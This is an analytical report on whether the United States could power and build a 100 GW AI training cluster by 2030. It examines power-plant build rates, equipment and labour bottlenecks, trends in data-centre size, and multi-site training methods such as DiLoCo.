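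As of August 2025, Reinhardt, whose company develops software for off-grid sites, knew of no data centre running on the Stripe study's design. He proposed testing the design at 1 MW, then 10 MW, then 100 MW, spending several months at each size and deliberately introducing faults. He warned that large solar farms have had electrical disturbances, which software would have to handle reliably before anyone trusted it with an expensive cluster. Starting those tests now would leave little time to build at the gigawatt scale by 2030.

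Most of the large off-grid plans rely on gas. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity in total. The largest one it describes, Oracle's 2.5 GW Project Jupiter in New Mexico, would use gas-powered fuel cells and could be delayed for years after a state official rejected its pipeline. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Pacifico, Zenith Volts and Fermi America propose gigawatt-scale energy solutions*, the renewable energy developer Pacifico Energy plans 5 GW of gas power and 1.8 GW of batteries by 2030 at GW Ranch, a site of just over 8,000 acres in Texas. The same land would hold about 1.9 GW of solar panels, enough for a constant load of only about 0.3 GW.

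## The build rate required, compared with what the United States adds

American developers added 53 GW of capacity to the grid in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026, which would be a record, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Developers tend to finish less than they plan. These totals also measure nameplate capacity, and more than three-quarters of the 2026 plan is solar panels and batteries, so the new plants would supply far less than 86 GW on average. Powering a 100 GW cluster would therefore take more than the year or two of ordinary construction one would estimate based on nameplate capacity alone.

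### How much of the plan gets built

| | Planned for 2026 | Completed January–June | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 11.5 GW | 26% |
| Batteries | 24.0 GW | 8.2 GW | 34% |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 5.5 GW | 46% |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 2.7 GW | 43% |
| **Total** | **86 GW** | **27.8 GW** | **32%** |

*Solar and Batteries Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (Climate Solutions News, 2026) reports the completed figures, which are EIA data. The wind figure covers only onshore farms, and two-thirds of it comes from one project, SunZia in New Mexico, which took about a decade to develop.

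Developers had finished a third of the plan by June, but they complete many projects late in the year. In 2025 they built 12 GW of solar in the first half and about 15 GW in the second. If 2026 follows the same pattern, they will finish about 26 GW of solar, or 60% of the planned amount. Batteries are doing somewhat better. EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) puts the fleet at 43.6 GW at the end of 2025, and Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) puts it at 55.7 GW at the end of September. If both figures use the same measure of capacity, developers had built half of the batteries planned for the year by then.

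In August, EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025) said developers planned to bring 64 GW online that year, but they delivered only 83% of it. The same percentage of the 86 GW planned for 2026 would be 71 GW, while the slow first half for solar suggests a total closer to 60 GW. A total of 60 to 70 GW therefore seems more likely than the full 86 GW.

Changes in tax credits may also have made 2026 an unusually busy year for solar. PV Tech's *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV* (2026) describes a rush to finish projects, or at least start building them, before the rules changed in July. It quotes an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie who expects the US to add roughly 44 GW of solar a year through 2031, counting the panels' full output rather than the lower official ratings of solar farms. She therefore forecasts several more busy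 years, but not the acceleration a 100 GW cluster would need.

### From nameplate to average output

Multiplying each part of the 2026 plan by its capacity factor gives the electricity it would supply on average. The solar and wind factors below are EIA's for 2024, as listed by SUN DAY (2026), a campaign for renewable energy. The gas factors come from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group.

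| | Planned for 2026 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 23.2% | 10.1 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 34.3% | 4.0 GW |
| Combined-cycle gas | 3.3 GW | 61% | 2.0 GW |
| Other gas | 3.0 GW | 20% | 0.6 GW |
| Batteries | 24.0 GW | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **86 GW** | | **16.7 GW** |

The gas rows understate how much power those plants could supply to a cluster, because owners run many gas turbines only when demand is high. If all 6.3 GW ran at 90%, gas would supply 5.7 GW and the total would rise to 19.8 GW. Even if developers completed a plan as large as 2026's every year, a 100 GW cluster would take everything the country adds for five or six years, at 16.7 to 19.8 GW a year.

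EDF uses higher capacity factors for new solar and wind farms, 27% and 46%. With those factors and the gas plants running at 90%, the 2026 plan would supply about 23 GW, and the 100 GW cluster would need a little over four years of additions at that rate. The 2025 additions would supply only about 10 to 12 GW on average, and at that pace the cluster would need eight to ten years. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need one and a half to two and a half years of additions at the 2026 rate.

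Batteries count as zero because they use slightly more electricity than they return. They can help the grid through a peak, but those installed in the second quarter of 2026 would empty in an average of 3.7 hours at full output, based on the power and energy figures in PV Tech's *US adds 17.1GW of clean power capacity in record Q2, ACP reports*. At that ratio, the 24 GW of batteries planned for the year would store enough energy to run a 100 GW cluster for 53 minutes.

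The totals also leave out plant closures. In the year to 1 September 2026, gas capacity rose by 5.3 GW, coal fell by 2.7 GW and nuclear didn't change, according to UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas in installed capacity in 2027*. The country's main sources of firm power therefore grew by only 2.6 GW, while developers were adding capacity at a near-record pace.

### Building gas plants at the pace of 2002

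A 100 GW cluster running on gas would need 108 to 140 GW of plants, including reserves. Spread over the four years from 2027 to 2030, that is 27 to 35 GW a year, or four to six times the gas capacity planned for 2026. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need 8 to 14 GW a year, or 1.3 to 2.2 times the 2026 plan. In both cases, these plants would be in addition to those that other customers need.

The country has built gas plants faster than this before. In 2002 developers added about 58 GW of capacity, nearly all of it gas, and from 2001 to 2003 they added well over 100 GW. Federal rules in the 1990s had opened wholesale electricity markets to independent companies, which borrowed heavily to build plants and planned to sell the power at market prices. Gas had been cheap for years, combined-cycle plants had become much more efficient, and turbine makers had expanded to meet the orders.

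The boom ended badly for the companies that built the plants. Power prices fell as the plants opened, gas became more expensive, and lenders pulled back after the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001. NRG and Mirant, two of the largest independent power companies, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

So American crews, permitting offices and pipelines have supported construction at about twice the yearly rate that a 100 GW cluster would need. That construction happened without a national emergency, because investors expected to make money. This is the best evidence in favour of Aschenbrenner's plan. But the developers who finished plants in 2002 had ordered their turbines years earlier, from factories that could ship them, while a buyer who orders a large turbine today will wait until 2031. A similar boom would therefore more plausibly peak in 2032 or 2033 than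 in 2029.

### What developers plan to build by 2030

Estimates of planned gas capacity differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because some include every announced project while others include only those likely to be finished soon.

| Count | What it includes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, end of September 2025 | fossil plants planned for 2025–2030, almost all gas | 119.6 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2025 | gas plants under construction or in pre-construction | 114 GW |
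| EDF, from EIA data, start of 2025 | planned fossil plants | 51.6 GW |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, November 2025 | gas plants very likely to open by November 2028 | 9.0 GW |

The first figure comes from Micek and the second from Maguire's *US gas power capacity set for big jump as renewables growth slows* (2025). The third comes from Taylor and Reolfi's *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a report that EDF published in October 2026. The last comes from pv magazine's *US solar capacity overtakes wind* (2026).

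Even by the largest count, the gas plants that companies had announced by late 2025 would provide only roughly enough power for a 100 GW cluster, and only if all of them were built and served the cluster. But utilities and developers of other data centres are counting on many of the same plants.

Planned gas capacity has been growing quickly. S&P Global (2025) counted 80 GW in the first quarter of 2025 and 106 GW, across 188 plants, in the second, but warned that supply bottlenecks made some of the dates uncertain. The American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026), which counts differently, reports that gas capacity under development grew by 62% between 2024 and 2025. Taylor and Reolfi expect a sharp rise in new fossil plants if developers keep to their schedules, which would return them only to the share of new capacity they had in the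 early 2010s.

Cancellations are a small part of the problem. Developers cancelled 2.9% (1.5 GW) of the fossil capacity they had planned at the start of 2025, and 4.7% of the solar, wind, battery and other clean capacity. These figures exclude delays, and a two-year delay can be as bad as a cancellation for a 2030 deadline.

Taylor and Reolfi found about 285 GW of capacity of all types planned or under construction in the second quarter of 2026, with 99% of it due by 2031. Only a fraction of such a total would reach a cluster as steady power. An earlier EDF table lists 192.5 GW of planned solar, wind and gas plants, which would supply an average of 66 GW. Running the gas plants at 90% of capacity would raise that to 83 GW, still short of 100 GW even if every plant on the list supplied only the cluster.

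The federal energy regulator's latest forecast is similar. By August 2029 it expects 123.6 GW of new renewable capacity and a net gain of 11.6 GW in fossil and nuclear capacity, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. If the mix of solar and wind matches its earlier forecast, the renewable plants would produce about 31 GW on average. The fossil and nuclear plants could add about 10 GW, for a total of about 41 GW in three years. That would be just about enough for a 30 to 40 GW cluster if no one else's demand grew.

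These figures may leave out some plants built for data centres. EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) covers existing and proposed units at plants of 1 MW or more, but EIA designed the survey for plants connected to the grid, and a completely isolated plant may not have to report. Any omission matters more each year as developers turn to on-site gas. But the 12 large off-grid projects that Axios described total only 10.6 GW. If all of them were missing from EIA's data and opened by 2030, they would add less than 3 GW a year.

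### China's rate of construction

China added more than 400 GW of power capacity to its grid in 2024, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). The gap is real, but Anthropic has reason to stress it because it develops AI models and wants the government to make data centres easier to build.

It also holds after converting capacity to average output. About 280 GW of China's additions were solar, 80 GW were wind and 54 GW were coal and gas, with hydroelectric and nuclear making up most of the rest. At American capacity factors for solar and wind, the year's additions would supply an average of 125 to 150 GW, depending on how much the coal and gas plants ran. China's solar and wind farms generate less per gigawatt of capacity than American ones, so the actual average is probably nearer 100 GW. China therefore added about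 enough in one year to run Aschenbrenner's cluster, while the United States would need at least four years of additions as large as the record amount it has planned for one year.

The comparison is with China's boom, which may be fading. In November 2026, PV Tech reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, saw a huge downturn in Chinese solar construction. China's grid could also absorb the new plants because electricity use across its economy was rising every year, and China did not divert a year's additions to a single site.

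Anthropic attributes much of China's speed to permits. Construction permits there typically take three to six months, while American projects can spend years on federal environmental review and local zoning. Faster permits would help the United States, but China's speed also comes from the factories, equipment suppliers and crews it built up over decades, which can add hundreds of gigawatts a year.

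### Transformers and electricians

A new power plant needs transformers to raise its voltage for transmission, and the customer needs more to lower it again. The plant also needs circuit breakers to disconnect equipment when there is a fault. Anthropic reported in 2025 that American manufacturers were taking about three years to deliver either type of equipment.

A three-year wait leaves little slack. A developer who ordered in January 2027 would get the equipment in January 2030 and have most of a year to install it, but one who ordered in January 2028 would miss the deadline. A 100 GW cluster would also need a lot of large transformers, about 200 at the power plants and another 200 at the data centres if each handles 500 MW. Building the plants next to the data centres would avoid some of these, since the power wouldn't have to travel at high voltage.

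Anthropic also lists electricians among the workers in short supply. Building 100 GW of data centres all at once would require 417,000 workers. If each site took two years and the developer spread the work evenly over four, it would need about 208,000 at a time. Neither figure includes workers building power plants.

Higher pay can draw electricians from other industries, but it can't produce many experienced ones by 2030, because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, so a shortage of electricians is a less rigid limit than the wait for a transformer. It would probably raise wages, slow the work and lead to more mistakes.

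### What a wartime effort could speed up

Aschenbrenner expects American industry to mobilise on a scale the country hasn't seen for a long time. If the government treated the cluster as urgently as a war, ordinary waiting times would no longer be a fair guide to how quickly it could be built. That would depend on which waiting times shrank, and by how much.

| Limit | Ordinary wait | What money can do | What emergency powers can do |
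|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | often years | little | remove most of the wait |
| Connecting a plant to the grid | 4–6 years | pay for on-site plants instead | order utilities to connect it |
| New transmission lines | over 10 years on average | little | skip state reviews, but not construction |
| Transformers and breakers | about 3 years | outbid other buyers, fund new factories | move the cluster up the queue |
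| Large gas turbines | delivery in 2031 | outbid other buyers, fund new factories | move the cluster up the queue at US factories |
| Electricians | 4–5 years of training | attract people from other work | little |

Permitting would be the easiest constraint to relax. Anthropic argues that the president could do a lot without new laws. Agencies could lease military and Energy Department land for data centres, which would avoid state and local zoning, and could cover many projects with one environmental review. The Energy Department could partner on transmission projects to bypass lengthy state reviews. Faster permitting would help most in the next two years, because most approvals have to come before construction starts. A gas plant that takes two years to build needs its permits by the end of 2028 to run by the end of 2030.

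The Energy Department is already using one emergency power to order plants to stay open. The Institute for Energy Research (2026), an advocacy group that favours fossil fuels, counts more than 4,300 MW of coal and gas plants running past their planned closing dates under such orders. According to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026), owners had planned to retire 12.3 GW in 2025 but closed only 4.6 GW, and they scheduled nearly 11 GW for 2026. Keeping old plants open is quicker than building new capacity, but it can supply only a few gigawatts a year, from plants that are often expensive to run and prone to breakdowns.

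Equipment is harder to speed up. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require American manufacturers to fill government-backed orders first. This could get the cluster turbines that utilities and other data centres have reserved, but it wouldn't increase the number made. The plans of GE Vernova, the largest American maker, imply that it will make about 45 GW of turbines in 2027 and 2028, the years that matter for a 2030 deadline. With steam turbines added, they could support at most about 70 GW of combined-cycle plants. Taking all of them would therefore be enough for a cluster of 30 to 40 GW but not for one of 100 GW, and it would leave GE Vernova's other customers worldwide with none.

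New factories could raise the total, but even in wartime they took years to reach full output. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in the spring of 1941 and reached its goal of a bomber an hour in 1944. On that timetable, a turbine factory begun in early 2027 would reach full output in 2030, well over a year after the last turbines would have to ship. The government could save time by expanding existing plants and running more shifts. It would have to do the same at the few foundries that cast turbine blades, which are probably the slowest part of the supply chain to expand.

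Many of the waits for turbines, transformers, trained workers and permits can run in parallel, so a developer that started them all in the same month would wait only for the slowest. Private companies rarely do this because they risk paying for equipment they can't use if a permit is refused. A government could accept that risk, and this is probably the largest time saving a mobilisation could offer. The saving shrinks with every month before someone places the orders.

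If the government put the cluster first in every queue, everyone else who needs new power plants would also have to wait. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by about 224 GW over the next decade, 69% more than it forecast a year earlier, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Data centres account for much of this growth, so some of it overlaps with the cluster's demand. Homes, factories and other businesses account for the rest.

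## How large clusters have become, and whether one could be split among many sites

The largest AI data centres have so far kept up with Aschenbrenner's table, which lists a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and one of a million for 2026. Epoch AI finds that Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 in September 2024. Its owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI), had built it in four months, according to SemiAnalysis. Colossus 2, the company's next site, had no working chips in early September 2025 and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026.

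| Row | Aschenbrenner's cluster | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000, about 150 MW of IT power |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1,475,000, 1.2 GW of IT power |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | Planned: 3.7 million at Hyperion, or 2.3 GW of IT power at Fairwater Wisconsin |

The 150 MW figure is based on 1.5 kW per H100. Single sites begin to fall short of his figures in the 2028 row. Including cooling and electrical losses, Fairwater Wisconsin would draw 2.7 to 3.2 GW, less than a third of his power figure, and Hyperion would have little more than a third of the computing.

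But a training cluster can be smaller or larger than a single site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, so the largest training run there may use only part of the site. A developer can also link several sites into one larger cluster, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon so far.

### Three extrapolations to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is facility power, so the starting point should be too. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, and the average overhead across Epoch AI's sites is 30%, which gives about 1.6 GW. The end of 2030 is 49 months after November 2026:

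1.6 GW × 2^(49 ÷ 10) = about 48 GW

Pilz and colleagues found slower growth in an earlier and longer series, with power doubling every year. They projected 9 GW for 2030, roughly five doublings from 0.3 GW in 2025. Aschenbrenner's rate, tenfold every two years, is the fastest of the three.

| Growth rate | 2030, from the original starting point | End of 2030, from Colossus 2 today | Reaches 100 GW, from Colossus 2 today |
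|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 months | 42 GW | 48 GW | late 2031 |
| Doubling every year | 9 GW | 27 GW | late 2032 |
| Tenfold every two years | 100 GW | 178 GW | mid-2030 |

The 42 GW in the first row is projected from the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI gave for Colossus 2 in September. It consists of 32 GW of IT power plus overhead, and the same projection would reach 100 GW in early 2032. Yearly doubling gives 27 GW instead of 9 GW because the record has grown much faster than one doubling a year since early 2025.

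The ten-month doubling time is based on little more than two years of data, and the table extends it for another four. Epoch AI's companion series on computing capacity has ten observations from only a handful of sites, and the power series covers the same short period. Starting from a new record also makes the projections look higher, because the record does not rise again until someone builds a larger site. In early November, Epoch AI still ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 MW. The difference between New Carlisle and the new record site is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's estimates.

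Construction plans point to slower growth in power. If power doubled every ten months, the largest site would have about 4.2 GW of IT power by the spring of 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, should have 2.26 GW by then. If it is the largest site in 2028 and the ten-month doubling resumes afterwards, the largest site at the end of 2030 will draw about 26 GW. If growth instead continues at the slower pace between Colossus 2 and Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site will draw only about 8 GW.

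Better chips probably explain some of the slowdown. Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more computing than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects the record for computing to return to its trend, using much less power than the old chips would need. A developer could still exceed this forecast, since the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years. But Epoch AI has reviewed every known project that could plausibly set a record, and it thinks computing at the largest site is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

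The single-site trend therefore gives between 8 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. That range includes the 30 to 40 GW that 100 million H100-equivalents would probably need, and it overlaps with the EPRI forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run. Reaching 100 GW would take growth close to Aschenbrenner's rate in the same years that the largest known projects fall below that rate.

### Sites under construction, and sites on paper

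These are the largest sites on which builders have started work, ranked by their planned size:

| Site | Planned IT power | Planned completion | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 450,000 H100-equivalents in April |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 1,037 MW running in November |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,750 MW | 2028 | none running in February |
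| Hyperion (Meta) | 1,632 MW | 2028 | none running in April |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 1,246 MW running in November |

Together they would have 9.1 GW of IT power and draw about 12 GW, so even a cluster that networked all five would be only about an eighth of the way to 100 GW. The New Mexico site may be delayed, since it appears to be Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus that lost its gas pipeline.

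Announced plans are much larger than this. Meta's plans for Hyperion go up to 7.5 GW, several times the capacity Epoch AI counts as far enough along to track. Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass say they have designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate programme will pass 9 GW across its American sites by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. Uptime Intelligence (2026) reports that the proposed capacity of new sites over 100 MW kept growing at a record pace in the first half of 2026, and that North America's share fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%.

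No company has announced anything close to 100 GW in one place. In 2024 IFP expected the largest clusters of 2030 to use about 5 GW and to span several data centres. Reaching 100 GW by then therefore depends on whether many sites can operate as a single cluster.

### How sites can train one model together

The simplest way to divide a training run is by data. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the training text. It calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments, one for each parameter, that would have improved the model's answers. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the result everywhere, so the copies stay identical, before starting on the next batch.

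The chips may have to wait during the exchange, so its length matters:

exchange time = update size ÷ bandwidth + signal delay

For a model with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, an update is 192 billion bits and takes 38 seconds to send over a link of 5 billion bits a second (5 Gbps). If the chips need only a few seconds for each batch, they will spend most of their time waiting. Developers can fix this by buying more bandwidth or exchanging updates less often.

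Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* takes the first approach for a 10 GW cluster. Its plan uses 23 gas plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity. One of them, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. A data centre would be built near each plant, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the data centres.

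The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments). Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to process a batch every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, about a quarter of a second, for the exchange.

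The update is 1,152 trillion bits. Sending it over links that carry 6,000 trillion bits a second (6 Pbps) takes 0.19 seconds, and light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km through glass. The total of about 0.22 seconds just fits within the time allowed. If the sites can't calculate and communicate at the same time, the run takes 105 days instead of 100. Over an ordinary 10 Gbps business connection, a single exchange would take 32 hours.

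Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, excluding servers.

The design's network plan is more convincing than its power plan. Epoch AI itself doubts that these plants would be available. The grid needs them when demand peaks, and several are in PJM's overstretched territory. The design does show that the distance between sites needn't prevent a 10 GW cluster from being split up.

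### From 23 sites to 100

Epoch AI's method also gives a rough design for 100 sites of 1 GW each. Suppose the cluster does ten times as many calculations, and the developer uses them to make both the model and the training data 3.2 times larger. If the useful batch size grows with the square root of the data, as Epoch AI assumes, the numbers become:

| | 10 GW, 23 sites | 100 GW, 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
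| Parameters | 72 trillion | 228 trillion |
| Time to process a batch | 4.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange (5%) | 0.24 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Length of fibre | 4,800 km | 10,000 km |
| Signal delay | 0.02 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Bandwidth needed | 6 Pbps | 45 Pbps |
| Cost of the network | $0.4 billion | about $4.6 billion |

The 10,000 km is an assumption, and more efficient chips would raise the required bandwidth further. But even several times $4.6 billion would be a tiny fraction of the $3 trillion cost of a 100 GW cluster. A 1 GW site full of the servers in Epoch AI's design would have about 147 Pbps of external network ports, enough for a 45 Pbps link to each of two neighbours with some left for traffic within the site.

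Spending more on bandwidth wouldn't shorten the signal delay. Light would take the whole 0.13 seconds just to travel through about 27,000 km of fibre. The fibre linking a hundred sites scattered across the country would therefore have to follow a fairly direct route, or the training run would be slower.

Breakdowns are a worse problem than distance. When every site waits for every other, one failure stops the whole cluster. If each site works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 23 sites will be working at once 79% of the time, but all 100 only 37% of the time. Raising each site to 99.9% would raise the figure for 100 sites to 90%, but would require more spare generators and batteries at each site.

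Individual chips fail too. A 100 GW cluster of B200s would have around 50 million chips. If each failed once a year, one would fail every 0.6 seconds on average. A cluster this large can only work if training continues when part of it goes offline.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the best-known way to reduce the traffic. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, *H*, and only then compares its copy of the model with the one it started from:

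average change = sum of (starting model − site's current model) ÷ number of sites

The sites treat this average as a gradient, add momentum, which carries forward part of earlier adjustments, and restart from the same improved model. Exchanging once every *H* steps cuts traffic by a factor of *H*. A later version sends the model in pieces at different times, so the links don't carry it all at once.

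If *H* were 100, for example, the 100-site cluster would have about 13 seconds for each exchange instead of 0.13, so signal delay would hardly matter. The bandwidth it needs would fall from 45 Pbps to about 0.27, not much more than the MAREA cable can carry.

This version still makes fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, removes the wait. Once enough groups of chips are ready, a central program collects their updates without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down rejoins later with a current copy of the model.

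The researchers simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, and measured how much of the cluster's time went into useful work:

| Independent groups | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

They also give the rule of thumb that a cluster divided into independent groups does useful work for about the same share of the time as a single cluster the size of one group. If 50 million chips were split evenly among 100 sites, with the 500,000 chips at each site forming one group, the cluster would do useful work roughly 70% of the time. With four groups at each site, the figure would be nearly 90%. Both estimates apply the rule far beyond the simulations, which stopped at 16 groups.

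The longer sites train separately, the more their models diverge, and averaging the models loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Slower sites also send their updates late, and *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that a late update can push parts of the model in the opposite direction from the other sites' updates. Its correction lowers the model's error by up to 7.5% compared with one standard method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly so that the sites spend less time waiting, and finds a trade-off between keeping chips busy and keeping training stable. Researchers are still working out how much quality is lost, and nobody knows how much a frontier model trained across 100 sites would lose.

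Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, should make splitting a cluster easier. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication, because a site needs only a recent copy of the model and sends back text and scores. Sending even the 228-trillion-parameter model over a link of a trillion bits a second would take only about an hour, and the site could keep working with its old copy meanwhile. Epoch AI expects much of a 10 GW cluster's computing to go into generating such attempts and training data. The communication-heavy work could then stay within a few large sites, while dozens of others generated attempts and data for them.

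### What developers have tried

Real multi-site training is far smaller than any of these designs. The tests that Epoch AI and Google describe differ in what they stretched:

- Google split the training of Gemini 2.5, a leading model when it came out, among several data-centre buildings. They were close together, so this was a test of size more than distance.
- Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart in May 2025.
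- Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, as Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports. The links carried only 2 to 5 Gbps, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges.

Of the long-distance tests, Nvidia's used the largest model, but the model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design is more than 200 times larger. Google's result is better evidence that cheap, low-bandwidth links could work. In its simulations of eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps. In a separate comparison using Google's Gemma 4 models, it scored an average of 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. But the paper's experiments used thousands of real chips and only simulated the runs with millions.

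Neither physics nor the price of networks rules out splitting a cluster among 100 sites, and splitting has worked with four. A developer planning for 2030 would have to go from four sites to 100 and make the model thousands of times larger. Engineers can do most of this work while the power plants are being built, so splitting is a serious risk to the project but probably not the biggest source of delay.

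Epoch AI expects companies to delay splitting training among many sites for as long as they can. One large site is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail and could still be used if a future training method needed much more communication. Above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### What splitting solves

Splitting the cluster among many sites removes the need to bring 100 GW to one place. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 100 GW site that drew on distant power plants would need 14 to 17 of them. A 1 GW site would use part of the capacity of one. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

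Splitting a cluster among sites could also make it easier to fuel. A single 10 GW site with its own gas plants would burn 1.4 to 2.4 bcf/d, about as much as the Mountain Valley Pipeline can carry. Ten 1 GW sites could each connect to a different existing pipeline, if those pipelines have room.

Utilities may prefer smaller customers too. A utility that builds lines and plants for one enormous data centre still has to pay for them if the AI company fails. It could find new buyers for 1 GW more easily than for 10 GW.

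But splitting the cluster doesn't reduce the national totals. One hundred sites of 1 GW still need 108 to 140 GW of gas plants, or their equivalent, and the turbines for large plants still arrive in 2031. The sites together burn the same amount of gas and need at least as many electricians. A 10 GW cluster could run on the grid's spare capacity, as in Epoch AI's design, while a 100 GW cluster would use about all the spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found at their 0.5% curtailment limit.

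A hundred sites of this size would also be unprecedented. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres. They average about 0.2 GW of facility power, and only two have more than 1 GW of IT power. The developer would have to build about as many sites as Epoch AI tracks now, each five times the average size.

### Getting connected

A developer who wants grid power for a site has to apply for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and plants can carry the load. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months. An application filed in January 2027 would therefore finish this process in about August 2031, not counting the time to build any new lines. At that pace, a cluster needed by the end of 2030 can use the grid only at sites where someone applied by the middle of 2026.

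A developer could try to avoid the longest waits by keeping each site under 200 MW. It would then need more than 500 sites to reach 100 GW, and if each ran 99% of the time, all of them would be running at once less than 1% of the time. Training on such a cluster would require a method like Decoupled DiLoCo. Submitting more than 500 applications would also lengthen the queues.

Federal intervention could shorten the wait for a grid connection. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government to help utilities reform how they handle connections, and to keep the option of ordering connections for projects critical to national security. Such an order would move a site to the front of the queue, but if the local lines were already full, the site would still have to wait about a decade for new ones.

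On-site power avoids the queue. When Epoch AI published its 10 GW design in October 2025, it knew of no AI data centre with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. But the largest proposals that Uptime Intelligence found in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, and GW Ranch in Texas is planned to have 5 GW of gas generation. Splitting a cluster among off-grid sites makes each plant easier to build, but every site needs its own spare generators.

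Local opposition can also stop a project. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, cites a study that found public opposition had blocked or delayed $64.4 billion of data-centre projects, which ADNOC places in Northern Virginia and the surrounding PJM region. The figure is second-hand and combines cancellations with delays, so it is only a rough guide. At $30 billion per gigawatt including servers, it would represent about 2 GW of data centres, or more if it covers only the buildings.

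Splitting the cluster multiplies these disputes, since 100 sites could require 100 zoning decisions, as well as permits for fibre across many states. But each dispute matters less, because a county that refuses a 1 GW site removes only 1% of the cluster's capacity, and the developer can look for a replacement anywhere the fibre can reach.
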